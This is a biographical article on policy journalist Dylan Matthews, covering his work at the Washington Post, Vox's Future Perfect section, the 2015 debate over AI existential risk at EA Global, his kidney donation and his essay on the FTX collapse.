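# Dylan Matthews: a career from Harvard and Wonkblog to Vox's Future Perfect and grantmaking

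## From a teenage blog to the Washington Post, 2004–2014

Dylan Matthews is an American policy journalist. He wrote for the Washington Post and then, for almost twelve years, for the news site Vox, where he helped create Future Perfect, a section about the most effective ways to do good. Since December 2025 he has been an associate program officer at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

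Matthews's writing career began in February 2004 with a politics blog, which he wrote under the name Minipundit. In *So It's Come to This*, the first post of a newsletter he started after leaving Vox, he recalls that he had just turned fourteen, that the page was "catastrophically ugly," and that he mainly wanted a place to rant about politics without losing his middle-school friends. By his account, the blog led to an internship, which led to a job and then a couple more, and by 35 he had been writing for money for nearly half his life.

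He does not say which internship he means, but it was probably the one at The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, which lists Matthews as an editorial intern in the summer of 2008. He had just left high school in Hanover, New Hampshire. Editors at the Post later told their staff in a memo that he had worked at the Prospect and freelanced for the online magazine Slate before he turned eighteen. Poynter (2014), a journalism institute that reports on the news business, printed the memo in full. The editors were a few months off about the Prospect internship, since he turned eighteen early in 2008. His posts for the magazine were short and combative. In one, he suggested that an economic stimulus package must be too cautious if Martin Feldstein, a conservative economist, was attacking it from the left. In another, he objected to a newspaper column that described autism as a "frighteningly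 common affliction." He later wrote for The New Republic and for Salon, which published his piece on complaints about the Occupy movement at Harvard in November 2011.

### Harvard

Matthews was by then a senior there. His Coefficient Giving staff page, *Dylan Matthews*, lists an A.B. in social studies. Some biographies wrongly name the degree as social and political philosophy, though that is close to what he studied. As a student, he wrote that his coursework leaned toward abstract questions in moral philosophy. The Harvard Crimson's *Spring 2012 Columnists* (2012) introduced him as a columnist on structural obstacles to political progress and a past president of Perspective, a liberal campus monthly.

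In *The Lottery*, his best-argued student column, Matthews (2010) proposed that Harvard choose its students at random. In the version he preferred, high school seniors would rank colleges on a single application, colleges would set minimum grades and test scores, and a matching system like the one that places medical residents in hospitals would assign students to colleges. Failing that, Harvard could act alone and draw its 1,600 to 1,700 students by lot from the 80 to 90 percent of applicants who, according to its dean of admissions, were qualified.

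Matthews acknowledged that this would make the student body less excellent, and said that was the point. He argued that people talented enough to get into Harvard already have a great deal going for them, and that the college could probably do more good for people who don't. He cited research by the economists Alan Krueger and Stacy Berg Dale, who found that graduates of elite colleges earn more than other graduates, but no more than people who were admitted to an elite college and went elsewhere. That supports half of his case, that Harvard adds little to the earnings of the students it picks. It doesn't show whether the students Harvard rejects would gain more, because the second comparison includes only people whom elite colleges admitted.

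Two weeks before graduating in 2012, he returned to the subject through moral philosophy in *The Good, Yours and Mine*, published in The Harvard Crimson. He wrote that the philosopher he most consistently agreed with was Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century Cambridge utilitarian. Like other utilitarians, Sidgwick believed that people should act for everyone's well-being, but he could not prove that they had more reason to do so than to look after only themselves. Christianity resolved this conflict, since heaven and hell made virtue the selfish choice too, but Sidgwick had lost his faith. Matthews thought Harvard students had found a replacement in meritocracy, which let them believe that whatever was good for them was good for the world. His examples included classmates who took jobs in banking and told themselves they did so because the financial industry helps people.

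Matthews seriously considered graduate school in philosophy, but some mentors talked him out of it. He told the story years later on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The mentors argued that if he took consequentialism seriously (the view, shared by utilitarians, that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right), other careers were a more promising way to have an impact. He offered this as one possible reason why few academic philosophers are utilitarians, since people who accept the theory may leave the field because of it.

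### Wonkblog

Matthews already had the start of another career, because he had been writing for the Washington Post since at least the summer of 2010. He contributed between his first and last years at college to a blog on the Post's website run by Ezra Klein, a young policy blogger the paper had hired in 2009. *Reconciliation* (Matthews, 2010), a round-up from July 2010, lists what the two had published that day. Matthews had doubted the prospects of a campaign finance bill and explained how campaign finance works in Europe, and Klein had argued against raising the Social Security retirement age. Matthews also wrote a regular feature for Klein called the "Research Desk."

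A dispute with another campus writer illustrates Matthews's style at this stage and what a friendly reader thought it lacked. Mark Greif, an essayist at the literary journal n+1, had proposed a 100 percent tax on all income above $100,000 a year. Matthews answered on his own blog that no business would then pay anyone more than $100,000, so the tax would raise nothing, and that Greif should have read the literature and called some economists. Harvard Political Review's *How Not To Write About Policy (a response to Dylan Matthews)* granted that the proposal was absurd as policy. But Greif had said openly that he was practicing "political surrealism," asking for the impossible to bring out the principles behind it. The article argued that Matthews had judged an essay about freedom and wealth by how much revenue its tax would raise, and that he was wrong to suppose there is only one proper way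 to write about policy.

Klein's blog became Wonkblog in September 2011. It covered domestic policy and economics and was an early example of explanatory journalism, which gives readers the background they need to understand the news. Klein ran it alone at first, but by February 2013 it had a staff of five. At the Post, Matthews covered the Federal Reserve, the federal budget and tax policy, according to Advertising Week's *Dylan Matthews*, a speaker biography.

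Matthews began contributing to Wonkblog while still at Harvard and went full-time in 2012, the Post's editors wrote in a memo that Poynter printed. Other evidence supports this, including notes from April 2013 that give his title as staff reporter. Some online biographies correctly say he left in January 2014 but wrongly say he started in June 2013.

### GiveWell and earning to give

Those notes come from GiveWell, a nonprofit that analyzes charities to help donors decide where to give. In the spring of 2013, GiveWell was starting to explore whether donors could also do good by funding policy advocacy, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked Matthews for advice. *A conversation with Dylan Matthews on 04/10/13* (2013) summarizes the discussion in GiveWell's words, and Matthews was speaking for himself, not for the Post.

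Much of the talk was about tactics. Matthews thought it was generally harder to create change in Washington than to block it, and he credited much of health care reform's success to its backers convincing drug and insurance companies that it was good for them too. He saw sense in building up organizations ahead of time for issues that need one big bill, such as climate change or immigration. For foreign aid, where small steps are possible, he thought relationships with Congress and the administration might matter more.

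Karnofsky also asked Matthews where he would put the money. Unless he had "a ton of money," Matthews said, he would not give to environmental groups. He had just said that they had far less lobbying money than their opponents, but they already had an apparatus in place, so the next dollar might achieve less there than in a neglected field. He used the same reasoning about places at Harvard in his lottery column. He would also stay out of immigration, where businesses were already pushing for higher numbers. He was more interested in agricultural subsidies, foreign aid, and changes to probation and parole that would make people less likely to reoffend. He thought software patents might be easier to reform than the tax code. He doubted that organ sales would ever become legal, but thought some form of compensation for live donors might.

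Seven weeks later, on May 31, 2013, The Washington Post published his article "Join Wall Street. Save the world." It was about earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Matthews profiled or quoted several people who gave away unusual shares of what they earned:

| Person | Work | Giving, as described in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Trigg, 25 | Programmer at a high-frequency trading firm | Half of his salary |
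| Matt Wage | Finance | Half of his income |
| Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise | He was a developer at Google | At least 45 percent of their joint income; they lived on $10,000 in 2012 |
| Robbie Shade | Engineer at Google | 25 percent of his earnings |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher at Oxford | A promise of £1 million (about $1.5 million) over his life |

Only Trigg and Wage worked in finance, but the whole group shared an argument that Matthews traced to the philosopher Peter Singer. In a 1972 paper, Singer imagined a man who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond because a rescue would ruin his clothes and make him late for work. Nearly everyone condemns the man. Singer used the case to argue that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, and that this principle applies just as much to people dying of poverty far away.

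Matthews used GiveWell's estimate that its top-rated charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save a life for about $2,500 by paying for bed nets. That was 5 percent of the median American household's income. Someone in Trigg's position could earn well over $100,000 a year, and donating half of $100,000 would save twenty lives a year at that rate.

William MacAskill, Ord's colleague and fellow co-founder of Giving What We Can, extended the case for generous giving to Wall Street in a late 2011 talk at Oxford titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker." The number of lives a donor saves depends on the amount given, not the percentage of income. Matthews illustrated this with the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who made $5 billion in 2010. If Paulson kept $30,000 a year and gave away the rest, he could save 3,000 times as many lives in one year as Ord could in eighty. MacAskill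 also helped start 80,000 Hours, which advises people on ethical careers. Neither he nor Ord thought earning to give was the best choice for most people, and both intended to continue with advocacy. Singer was more enthusiastic and ranked it above his own profession, because he thought most philosophy professors make little difference compared with whoever would otherwise hold the job.

The article is compatible with Matthews's 2012 piece in the Crimson, which criticized classmates for going into banking. He had objected there to people who believed that the work itself helped the world, but the good Trigg does comes from the money he gives away. Trigg's case does depend on his job doing less harm than his donations do good, and Matthews had written in the Crimson of alumni at banks and hedge funds "contributing to financial crises."

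The article started an argument among bloggers. Felix Salmon, a financial journalist, disputed the claim that a known sum saves a life, and GiveWell replied in a post titled *The moral case for giving doesn't rely on questionable quantitative estimates*. At $25,000 a life, Trigg would save two lives instead of twenty, but under Singer's principle he should still give. The attention also seems to have brought in donors. Gifts to GiveWell's top charities from people giving less than $5,000 a year were up 45 percent on the year before at the end of the first quarter, and 100 percent at the end of the second. GiveWell (2013) thought media coverage was the likely cause and named the Wonkblog piece, a TED talk by Singer and a New York Times article, but nobody can separate their effects.

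### Know More

Matthews also worked on a lighter project in 2013, a Wonkblog spinoff called Know More, which went online on October 7. Its makers said it was for "people who like learning stuff." Klein had the idea, Yuri Victor of the Post built the site, and Matthews wrote most of it. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the future of news, the site added a chart, picture, video or scrap of text to a grid of images eight to ten times a day. Readers could click "Know More" to go straight to a fuller article, often on another publication's site, or "No More" to return to the grid. Klein said the design was meant to get people to leave the site.

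Know More's models were BuzzFeed and Upworthy, two sites that had become very good at producing things people share on social media. Matthews said he regarded both with respect and envy, though many newspaper journalists looked down on them. "It really irks me when people act like they're better than BuzzFeed," he told Nieman Lab, and he called it an extremely effective journalism outfit. He thought it would be a good sign for Know More if a middle-school teacher who had friended him years ago shared one of its posts.

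Matthews focused Know More on Facebook. He told Poynter (2013) that very few sites got their traffic from Twitter, and that journalists forget this because they like Twitter so much. He ran Know More's Facebook page himself and let its Twitter feeds update automatically.

Katharine Weymouth, the Post's publisher, gave Matthews her Publisher's Award for October. In a memo obtained by BuzzFeed, she wrote that Know More had been the most-read blog on the Post's website in its third week and was consistently in the top five. "At its heart, KnowMore is Dylan Matthews," she wrote. An award announcement is not a neutral source, and one week in first place may not mean much for a site of this kind. Matthews told Poynter that a single hit could account for a major share of a day's traffic, and that he had not worked out how to predict which posts would take off.

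Ten years later, in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Journalism in the age of AI (with Dylan Matthews)* (2023), he described the period as a short-lived opening in the market. He said some publishers had noticed they could game Facebook's algorithm with the right headlines and keywords. Upworthy was among the best at it. As he understood it, its staff had to write twenty headlines for every post, then ran A/B tests, which showed different versions to different readers to find the one that drew the most clicks. His own newspaper had never A/B tested a headline. Then Facebook changed its algorithm and Upworthy's traffic "fell off a cliff." He thought the digital publishers that survived were the ones that moved from one such opportunity to the next without investing too much in any of them.

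Matthews left the Post before he could see how the change would affect Know More. Klein had sought more than $10 million for a new venture that would build on Wonkblog, but Weymouth and Jeff Bezos, the paper's owner, turned him down. On January 21, 2014, the Post told its staff that Klein, Matthews and Melissa Bell, its director of platforms, were leaving to start the venture elsewhere. It became Vox. The Post said it would keep Wonkblog and Know More, and soon hired Ryan McCarthy from Reuters to oversee Wonkblog (Beaujon, *Reuters' Ryan McCarthy will oversee Washington Post's Wonkblog*).

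## The first years at Vox, 2014–2018

On January 26, 2014, Klein announced that his new site would belong to Vox Media, a digital publisher with its own publishing software. Vox went online on April 6 with a staff of about twenty. Lists of its founders usually include Klein, Bell and Matthew Yglesias, a blogger who came from Slate, but not Matthews. His staff biography describes him as one of the site's first three employees, starting in February 2014. By May 2015 he was a senior correspondent, according to Poynter (2015).

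In his 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Matthews said that daily news coverage "assumes a lot of background knowledge that a lot of people don't have." A report that a front has moved in the war in Ukraine, for example, may leave out why that front matters or what had been happening there before. He and his colleagues at Vox wanted to supply that background. Some of the work was interviewing, but much of it was pulling together information already online, in places such as government reports. In its early days the site also kept sets of bright yellow "cards" that defined terms such as "insurance exchange." Writers could update the cards and attach them to any story that needed them.

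### The same-sex marriage study

Two days after the launch, Matthews published an article titled "Simply talking to people about same-sex marriage makes them more tolerant," about an experiment by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that door-to-door canvassers had persuaded voters to support same-sex marriage, and that gay canvassers did especially well. People who lived with the voters supposedly became more supportive too, without talking to a canvasser.

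This was exciting because earlier research had suggested the opposite. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found that correcting people's false beliefs, for instance about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, could make them hold those beliefs more firmly. Matthews called the new result "kind of miraculous." The journal Science published the study that December, eight months after his article.

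Science retracted the same-sex marriage study on May 28, 2015, with Green's agreement but not LaCour's. *Science Retracts Same-Sex Marriage Study* (iMediaEthics, 2015) lists the journal's three reasons: misrepresentation of the incentives offered to survey participants, false statements about who sponsored the work, and the inability to produce the original data. Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, had uncovered the problem when they tried to build on the research. They noticed several irregularities, including an unusually high response rate, and the survey firm that had supposedly collected the data said it knew nothing about the project. LaCour then admitted to falsely describing some details of the data collection, iMediaEthics reported.

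On May 20, without waiting for the journal, Matthews published an article calling the experiment the previous year's biggest study in political science and "a complete fraud." In the opening, which a Portuguese-language blog reposted as *Fraude* (2015), he quoted his own "miraculous" line against himself. Vox also added a note to the original article saying that the study really was miraculous, because "it wasn't true." Many others had believed the study, and Poynter counted at least five news organizations that re-examined their stories. Still, although Matthews had found the result hard to believe in April 2014, the original headline presented it as a fact.

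### A weekend at Google

Much of Matthews's work at Vox was about poverty and how to reduce it. In November 2014 he published "26 charts and maps that show the world is getting much, much better," and he later wrote about a basic income experiment in Kenya, welfare reform and using gene editing against malaria. He also wrote often about the treatment of animals, and occasionally about AI. In August 2014 he interviewed Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* warned of the dangers of machines smarter than people. AI also came up in his profile of Open Philanthropy, then an offshoot of GiveWell and later his employer.

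Matthews attended his first EA Global, the main effective altruism (EA) conference, at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2, 2015. At the time, he still thought of EA mainly as a movement for bed nets and better conditions for farm animals. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he praised GiveWell for pushing philanthropy toward evidence and said that EA had already saved lives. But he worried that the movement was "very white, very male" and dominated by tech workers. It also seemed to him to be turning from global poverty to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), particularly AI.

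The main panel featured Bostrom, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Several attendees told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the risk of extinction. Years later, Matthews recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* that most of his conversations that weekend were about AI. He talked with Chris Olah, who worked on AI at Google; Amanda Askell, who was writing a philosophy PhD; and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal.

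The argument behind the "rounding error" remark began with Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains in computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would save about 10³⁰ lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them). By this reasoning, no program for the world's poor could do as much good.

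Matthews thought this reasoning could justify almost anything. He imagined a wizard who demands $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but with so many future lives at stake, the expected value of paying is still enormous. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging. Ball (2021) reprinted the passage approvingly six years later in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

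Matthews next objected that the probabilities are "literally just made up." A gift of $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ and save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or it might cut the risk by only about 10⁻⁶⁵ and save 10⁻¹³ of a life. The argument for donating depends on being able to tell these two cases apart, and he didn't believe anyone understood AI well enough to do that.

He also wasn't sure that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence alone would let a machine take over, or that advanced AI would pursue its own goals instead of working as a tool. Even if the danger was real, he saw few ways to tackle it except more AI research, which might make a disaster more likely. He suspected that the people at the conference were biased: "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

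### The replies

The best-known reply was Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes*, published on August 12, 2015. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog, challenged the smaller of Matthews's two numbers. He described an AI researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous machine when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie. He also has a winning lottery ticket in his pocket, a week after his last win. Alexander multiplied the odds of all this and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Matthews's lower figure therefore implied that the chance of a donation to AI safety averting a disaster was about as small as the chance of all these events happening.

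Alexander accepted that people often have to make up probabilities, but he thought the numbers should at least be believable. Otherwise anyone can add zeroes until the math agrees with their intuition, and EA depends on taking the math seriously when its conclusions are strange. He pointed out that Matthews cared deeply about animals, and that someone could use similar arguments to dismiss chickens in favor of families living on the minimum wage. Alexander gave less than a third of his own donations to existential risk, could not say whether other people should give to it, and wasn't asking everyone to put AI first.

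He also agreed with Matthews that arguments from tiny probabilities are unreliable. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) went further and rejected them outright. MIRI thought an AI catastrophe was likely if nobody worked to prevent one, and said it would turn to other projects if it decided the risk was remote. Part of the confusion came from the panel, where Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference. He told MIRI afterward that he meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world, not the chance of a catastrophe, and compared it to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

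Matthews doesn't seem to have misreported what people told him. Another attendee, commenting on a reply by the EA Forum writer Ryan Carey, said people at the conference had definitely used the tiny-probability argument. But that argument was not the best case for working on AI risk, and Matthews spent much less time on the better one. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey (2015) complained that Matthews gave only a paragraph to his doubts about AI itself. Carey cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI arriving between 2035 and 2050. He argued that being unsure whether AI is dangerous is a reason to put the probability of danger nearer to 50 percent than to zero.

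The case for spending on AI risk doesn't depend on 10⁵² future people either. In a second Slate Star Codex post, *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander estimated that the world spent less than $5 million a year on AI risk. If one year of that spending lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, each $1,000 would lower it by one in five billion. Counting only the 7.3 billion people alive in 2015, that would save about 1.5 lives on average. At GiveWell's 2013 estimate of $2,500 per life, $1,000 spent on bed nets would save 0.4. But if a year of AI safety spending lowered the risk by only one in ten million, bed nets would save more lives.

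Nobody in 2015 could show which of those figures was closer to the truth, so a version of Matthews's complaint about precision still holds. The surveys Carey relied on were weak evidence because earlier predictions about AI had often been badly wrong. The surveys also covered when AI would arrive, not whether anyone could make it safe. In the comments, Carey credited the field with some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book and meetings with governments, but he conceded that none of it yet showed how to make AI safe. He had a better answer to the worry that safety research would backfire, because people could also work on policy and forecasting, or on safety techniques that did little to make AI more powerful.

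Alexander disputed the claim that AI was taking over the movement in his second post. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 211 had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, even though AI groups had done the most to publicize the survey. Global poverty was the most popular of ten causes, and AI risk came fifth. Of about thirty events on the conference program, one was explicitly about AI and two were about existential risk more generally. Alexander thought AI looked dominant only because people were used to seeing it ignored.

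These figures show that AI was a minority interest in 2015, but not whether it was growing, as Matthews had claimed. Alexander admitted that he had only one year of survey data. He also hadn't attended the conference, and its program couldn't show what people talked about between sessions. Funding for AI risk was also starting to grow. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published the same month, put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million but noted that Musk had just donated $10 million for research grants in the field.

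Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, disputed Matthews's remark about computer science majors, replying that many of the first people to worry about AI were mathematicians and philosophers and that computer scientists had been relatively slow to come around. He added that the belief was hardly flattering, since it left many people anxious and convinced that they could do nothing. He also thought the argument would fail even if Matthews had the facts right, because nobody's judgment could count as evidence if experts' concern were dismissed as biased and everyone else's as uninformed.

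Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, were more conciliatory. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they said the article was well worth reading. They accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and should become more diverse, and they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty. They also noted that just before the AI panel, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to areas such as education and renewable energy.

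Matthews recalled that most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad, which made him sad because he dislikes conflict. In 2015 journalists could quote anything they heard at EA Global, but he says the organizers changed that rule for every later event because of him. He stood by his main point for years, though he has since written that he was wrong about AI.

### The 2016 award and the kidney article

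In 2016 the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a group run by and for autistic people, gave Matthews its Harriet McBryde Johnson Award for Non-Fiction Writing, honoring him as the year's most outstanding autistic journalist.

Matthews donated a kidney to a stranger in 2016. Surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore removed his left kidney on August 22, according to the extract from his article in *Dylan Matthews donated a kidney to a complete stranger*, and sent it to Cincinnati for a man whose name he didn't know. Some biographies date the donation to 2017, but that was when he wrote about it. He had considered donating since he was 19, when he read a New Yorker article by Larissa MacFarquhar about people who had given kidneys to strangers. "It just seemed obvious I should do this," he said in the program *Kidneys* (2019).

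In *Why I gave my kidney to a stranger*, published on April 11, 2017, Matthews (2017) encouraged readers to consider donating too and explained how one donation can help several people. The man in Cincinnati, whom he called Craig, had a relative who was willing to give him a kidney but wasn't a match. They agreed that if Craig got a kidney from someone else, the relative would donate to another patient. Three more people received kidneys through the chain that Matthews started.

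Matthews also set out the risks. Between 1.3 and 3.1 of every 10,000 living donors die from the operation. For someone with fifty years left, even the higher figure means an expected loss of less than a week of life. A transplant adds about ten years to the recipient's life and frees them from dialysis, which does only about a tenth of the work of healthy kidneys. Matthews can't take all the credit for the other three transplants, because each needed another willing donor, but the expected benefit looks much larger than the risk even if only Craig's transplant counts.

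The article persuaded at least one of his critics, Scott Alexander, who later gave a kidney to a stranger himself. In *My Left Kidney*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that "it began with a Vox article."

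## Future Perfect, 2018–2025

Matthews and Klein had been arguing for years about which subjects deserve coverage. In an October 2019 talk, *Future Perfect*, Kelsey Piper traced the argument to their time at the Post, when they covered the minutiae of Senate procedure. Matthews would ask whether a story was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was really important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria."

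In 2018 a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation let them try something closer to that. Vox launched Future Perfect on October 15, and Matthews (2018) set out its mission the same day in *Future perfect, explained*. He later said the question behind it was what they would write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, especially those that get little attention elsewhere. Klein told 80,000 Hours that the hardest thing in journalism is to keep your own sense of what matters when the rest of the industry has settled on something else. He thought effective altruism offered a different way to choose what to cover.

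Future Perfect borrowed effective altruism's tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how much is at stake, how much anyone can do about it, and how few people are already trying. Matthews had applied the neglectedness test in 2013, when he told GiveWell he wouldn't give to environmental groups. In Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), he gave the example of John Paul Getty, who loved art but never asked where his money could do the most good.

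Matthews co-founded Future Perfect and was its lead writer, but he was not its editor. He led the launch with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, and Klein also gets credit for creating the section. Matthews's Vox staff page listed him as "head writer" from 2018. It also listed him as a senior correspondent, but he had held that title since at least 2015, before Future Perfect began.

### Articles, podcasts and readers

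Future Perfect began with three writers: Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins. A year later it was publishing three or four articles a week, and its writers took turns introducing a twice-weekly newsletter.

Matthews hosted the section's podcast. Its first season covered unusual ideas for improving the world, and its second covered how donors have changed the movements they fund, sometimes for the worse. He also co-hosted The Weeds, Vox's policy podcast. He told Clearer Thinking that when he made podcasts he tried to pack everything a listener needed into 20 or 30 minutes. A friend told him this was a mistake, because people listen while they commute or do laundry and want something they can dip in and out of.

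Some subjects attracted far more readers than others. An article by Piper about the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days. Articles on global health and development, such as malaria, often reached few people beyond the 10,000 or so who read almost everything the section published.

Piper also looked for evidence that the section did any good. Donors who told GiveWell that Vox had influenced them gave about $250,000 in 2018. Many donors don't give a reason, so the total from donors Vox influenced was probably higher. But Future Perfect existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year. Most people donate in those weeks, but some of the money must have come from readers of Vox's earlier work.

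On Future Perfect's first anniversary, Matthews reviewed the section in its newsletter. He was proud of articles that had nothing to do with the day's news, including his own on preventing pesticide suicides and one of Piper's on the closing of the charity program No Lean Season. He wished he had written more about animals. He wrote that there is rarely any news about farm animals, "just the steady slaughter of billions of animals every year." He also wanted to learn more about politics in China and India, partly because their economies matter so much for ending poverty.

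His most ambitious article on animals, *The wild frontier of animal welfare* (Matthews, 2021), came out on April 21, 2021. In it, he asked whether people should care about the suffering of animals in forests and jungles as well as on farms. He began with Michelle Graham, who was studying how some snakes leap from trees. After five snakes in her lab died, she found almost no scientific research on what such animals' lives are like in the wild. She went on to run Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that works on the question. Matthews argued that conservation and environmental ethics have taught people to accept this suffering, or even embrace it. Wild Animal Initiative (2021) called the article the most far-reaching publicity its field had ever received.

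Most of his work was closer to ordinary policy journalism. These are some of his articles from 2025:

| Subject | Article | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | "How to save 400,000 babies a year" | It is possible to keep saving lives while foreign aid collapses |
| Pandemics | "The future to fighting airborne viruses is in…lamps?" | Lamps could stop the next Covid in mid-air |
| Poverty policy | "The reconciliation bill is Republicans doing what they do best" | The bill takes from the poor and gives to the rich |
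| Economics | "Manufacturing jobs are never coming back" | Putting Americans back to work in factories is impossible |
| Trade | "The influential paper that explains Trump's radical tariff policy" | Tariffs hurt the same people who lost out from globalization |

Matthews wrote about philanthropy throughout this period. In a 2024 article, for instance, he examined charities' offers to match donations with another donor's money.

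The team also published forecasts and scored them in public. In *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right*, Matthews, Samuel and Piper (2021) admitted that some of the 13 were lucky, such as the one about Georgia's Senate runoff, which the Democrats won. They also found that a prediction's exact wording matters a great deal when it is judged.

### Who paid for it

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over the first 14 months. A spokesman said the foundation was interested in the "big bets" that newly wealthy donors were making. According to 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, the section got very little editorial direction.

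Later funders had closer ties to the EA movement. The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry lists James McClave, a hedge fund investor, as a major donor in 2020, and his BEMC Foundation as one from 2021 to 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, gave in 2020 and 2021. By August 2022, the team had nine members.

That same month, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded the section $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange valued at $32 billion, and was one of effective altruism's two main funders. The other was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried had moved at least $1 billion of its customers' money to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he also owned.

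Matthews disclosed the grant near the top of his long essay on the scandal, *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Vox, December 12, 2022). Vox had paused the project and was still deciding what to do with the money. Returning it might not help FTX's customers, because nobody could be sure where it would end up. He wished Vox had never taken it, since it had paid for no reporting and put the section's reputation at risk. But he didn't think the decision had been wrong at the time, because news organizations were short of money and there had been little reason to think Bankman-Fried's was stolen.

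### Effective altruism and FTX

Matthews had written another long article about effective altruism in August 2022, before FTX collapsed. He described a movement that was richer, weirder and more politically powerful than the one he had met in 2013, when it was "a small clique of philosophy nerds" giving away parts of modest incomes. He thought the new billions could greatly increase the good the movement did or undermine it, and he admitted he found it hard to write about the movement dispassionately. He called FTX's use of Super Bowl ads to draw ordinary people into cryptocurrency morally questionable, but he still expected Bankman-Fried to spend billions on very good causes.

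The December essay was more personal. Matthews was most disturbed by how much of himself he saw in Bankman-Fried, who had also grown up in a college town among left-leaning intellectuals and embraced utilitarianism at a young age.

Matthews rejected several popular explanations. He still thought earning to give made sense in most cases. A trader who takes a job at an existing fund replaces someone who would have done much the same work, but Bankman-Fried built new companies that took risks nobody would otherwise have taken. Matthews also didn't blame longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top priority. Most longtermist spending went to preventing pandemics and other disasters that could kill people alive today. And he didn't want reformers to refuse billionaires' money. The United States has few large membership groups left to pay for political change, and only 6.1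 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2021. Rich donors had also supported abolition and the lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

Instead, he blamed the movement's culture, starting with the influence of academic philosophers. Philosophers get ahead by defending surprising conclusions, a habit that is useful in a seminar but dangerous in an organization with billions to spend. At Harvard, Matthews had named the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick as the philosopher he most often agreed with. Now he wrote that if a theory's conclusions are ugly enough, "you should just junk the theory, or temper it." One way to temper utilitarianism is to forbid some acts, such as killing, whatever good they might do.

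His main example was a bet that the economist Tyler Cowen had put to Bankman-Fried in an interview. Each round has a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 percent, so someone who cares only about the expected total should never stop. After ten rounds that total is about 1.22 Earths, but the player has only a 1-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise has none. Matthews had made a similar complaint in 2015, when he argued that reasoning from a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives could justify almost anything.

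He suspected that the same reasoning had guided the business. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, reportedly told her staff that she and Bankman-Fried had to choose that summer between letting Alameda default and using FTX customers' money to try to save it, at the risk of losing both companies. That account was still unconfirmed when he wrote.

Matthews wanted the movement to become more cautious and more professional. Nothing had separated Bankman-Fried from his giving. Matthews had never met him, but people from Bankman-Fried's charitable and political networks sometimes emailed Matthews story ideas and copied Bankman-Fried. If an independent foundation had controlled the money, the scandal would have done less damage to the pandemic charities Bankman-Fried supported. This is a good argument about how to run a foundation, but an independent foundation wouldn't have helped FTX's customers.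 Only the other half of Matthews's advice, about moral limits, deals with what happened to them.

Matthews didn't give up on effective altruism. GiveWell estimated that donations it directed to four charities had saved 57,000 lives in 2021 alone. Matthews contrasted this with the gifts of other billionaires, including John Paulson, who had given $400 million to Harvard. In 2013, Matthews had used Paulson's fortune to show how many lives a financier could save.

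### An effective altruist covering effective altruism

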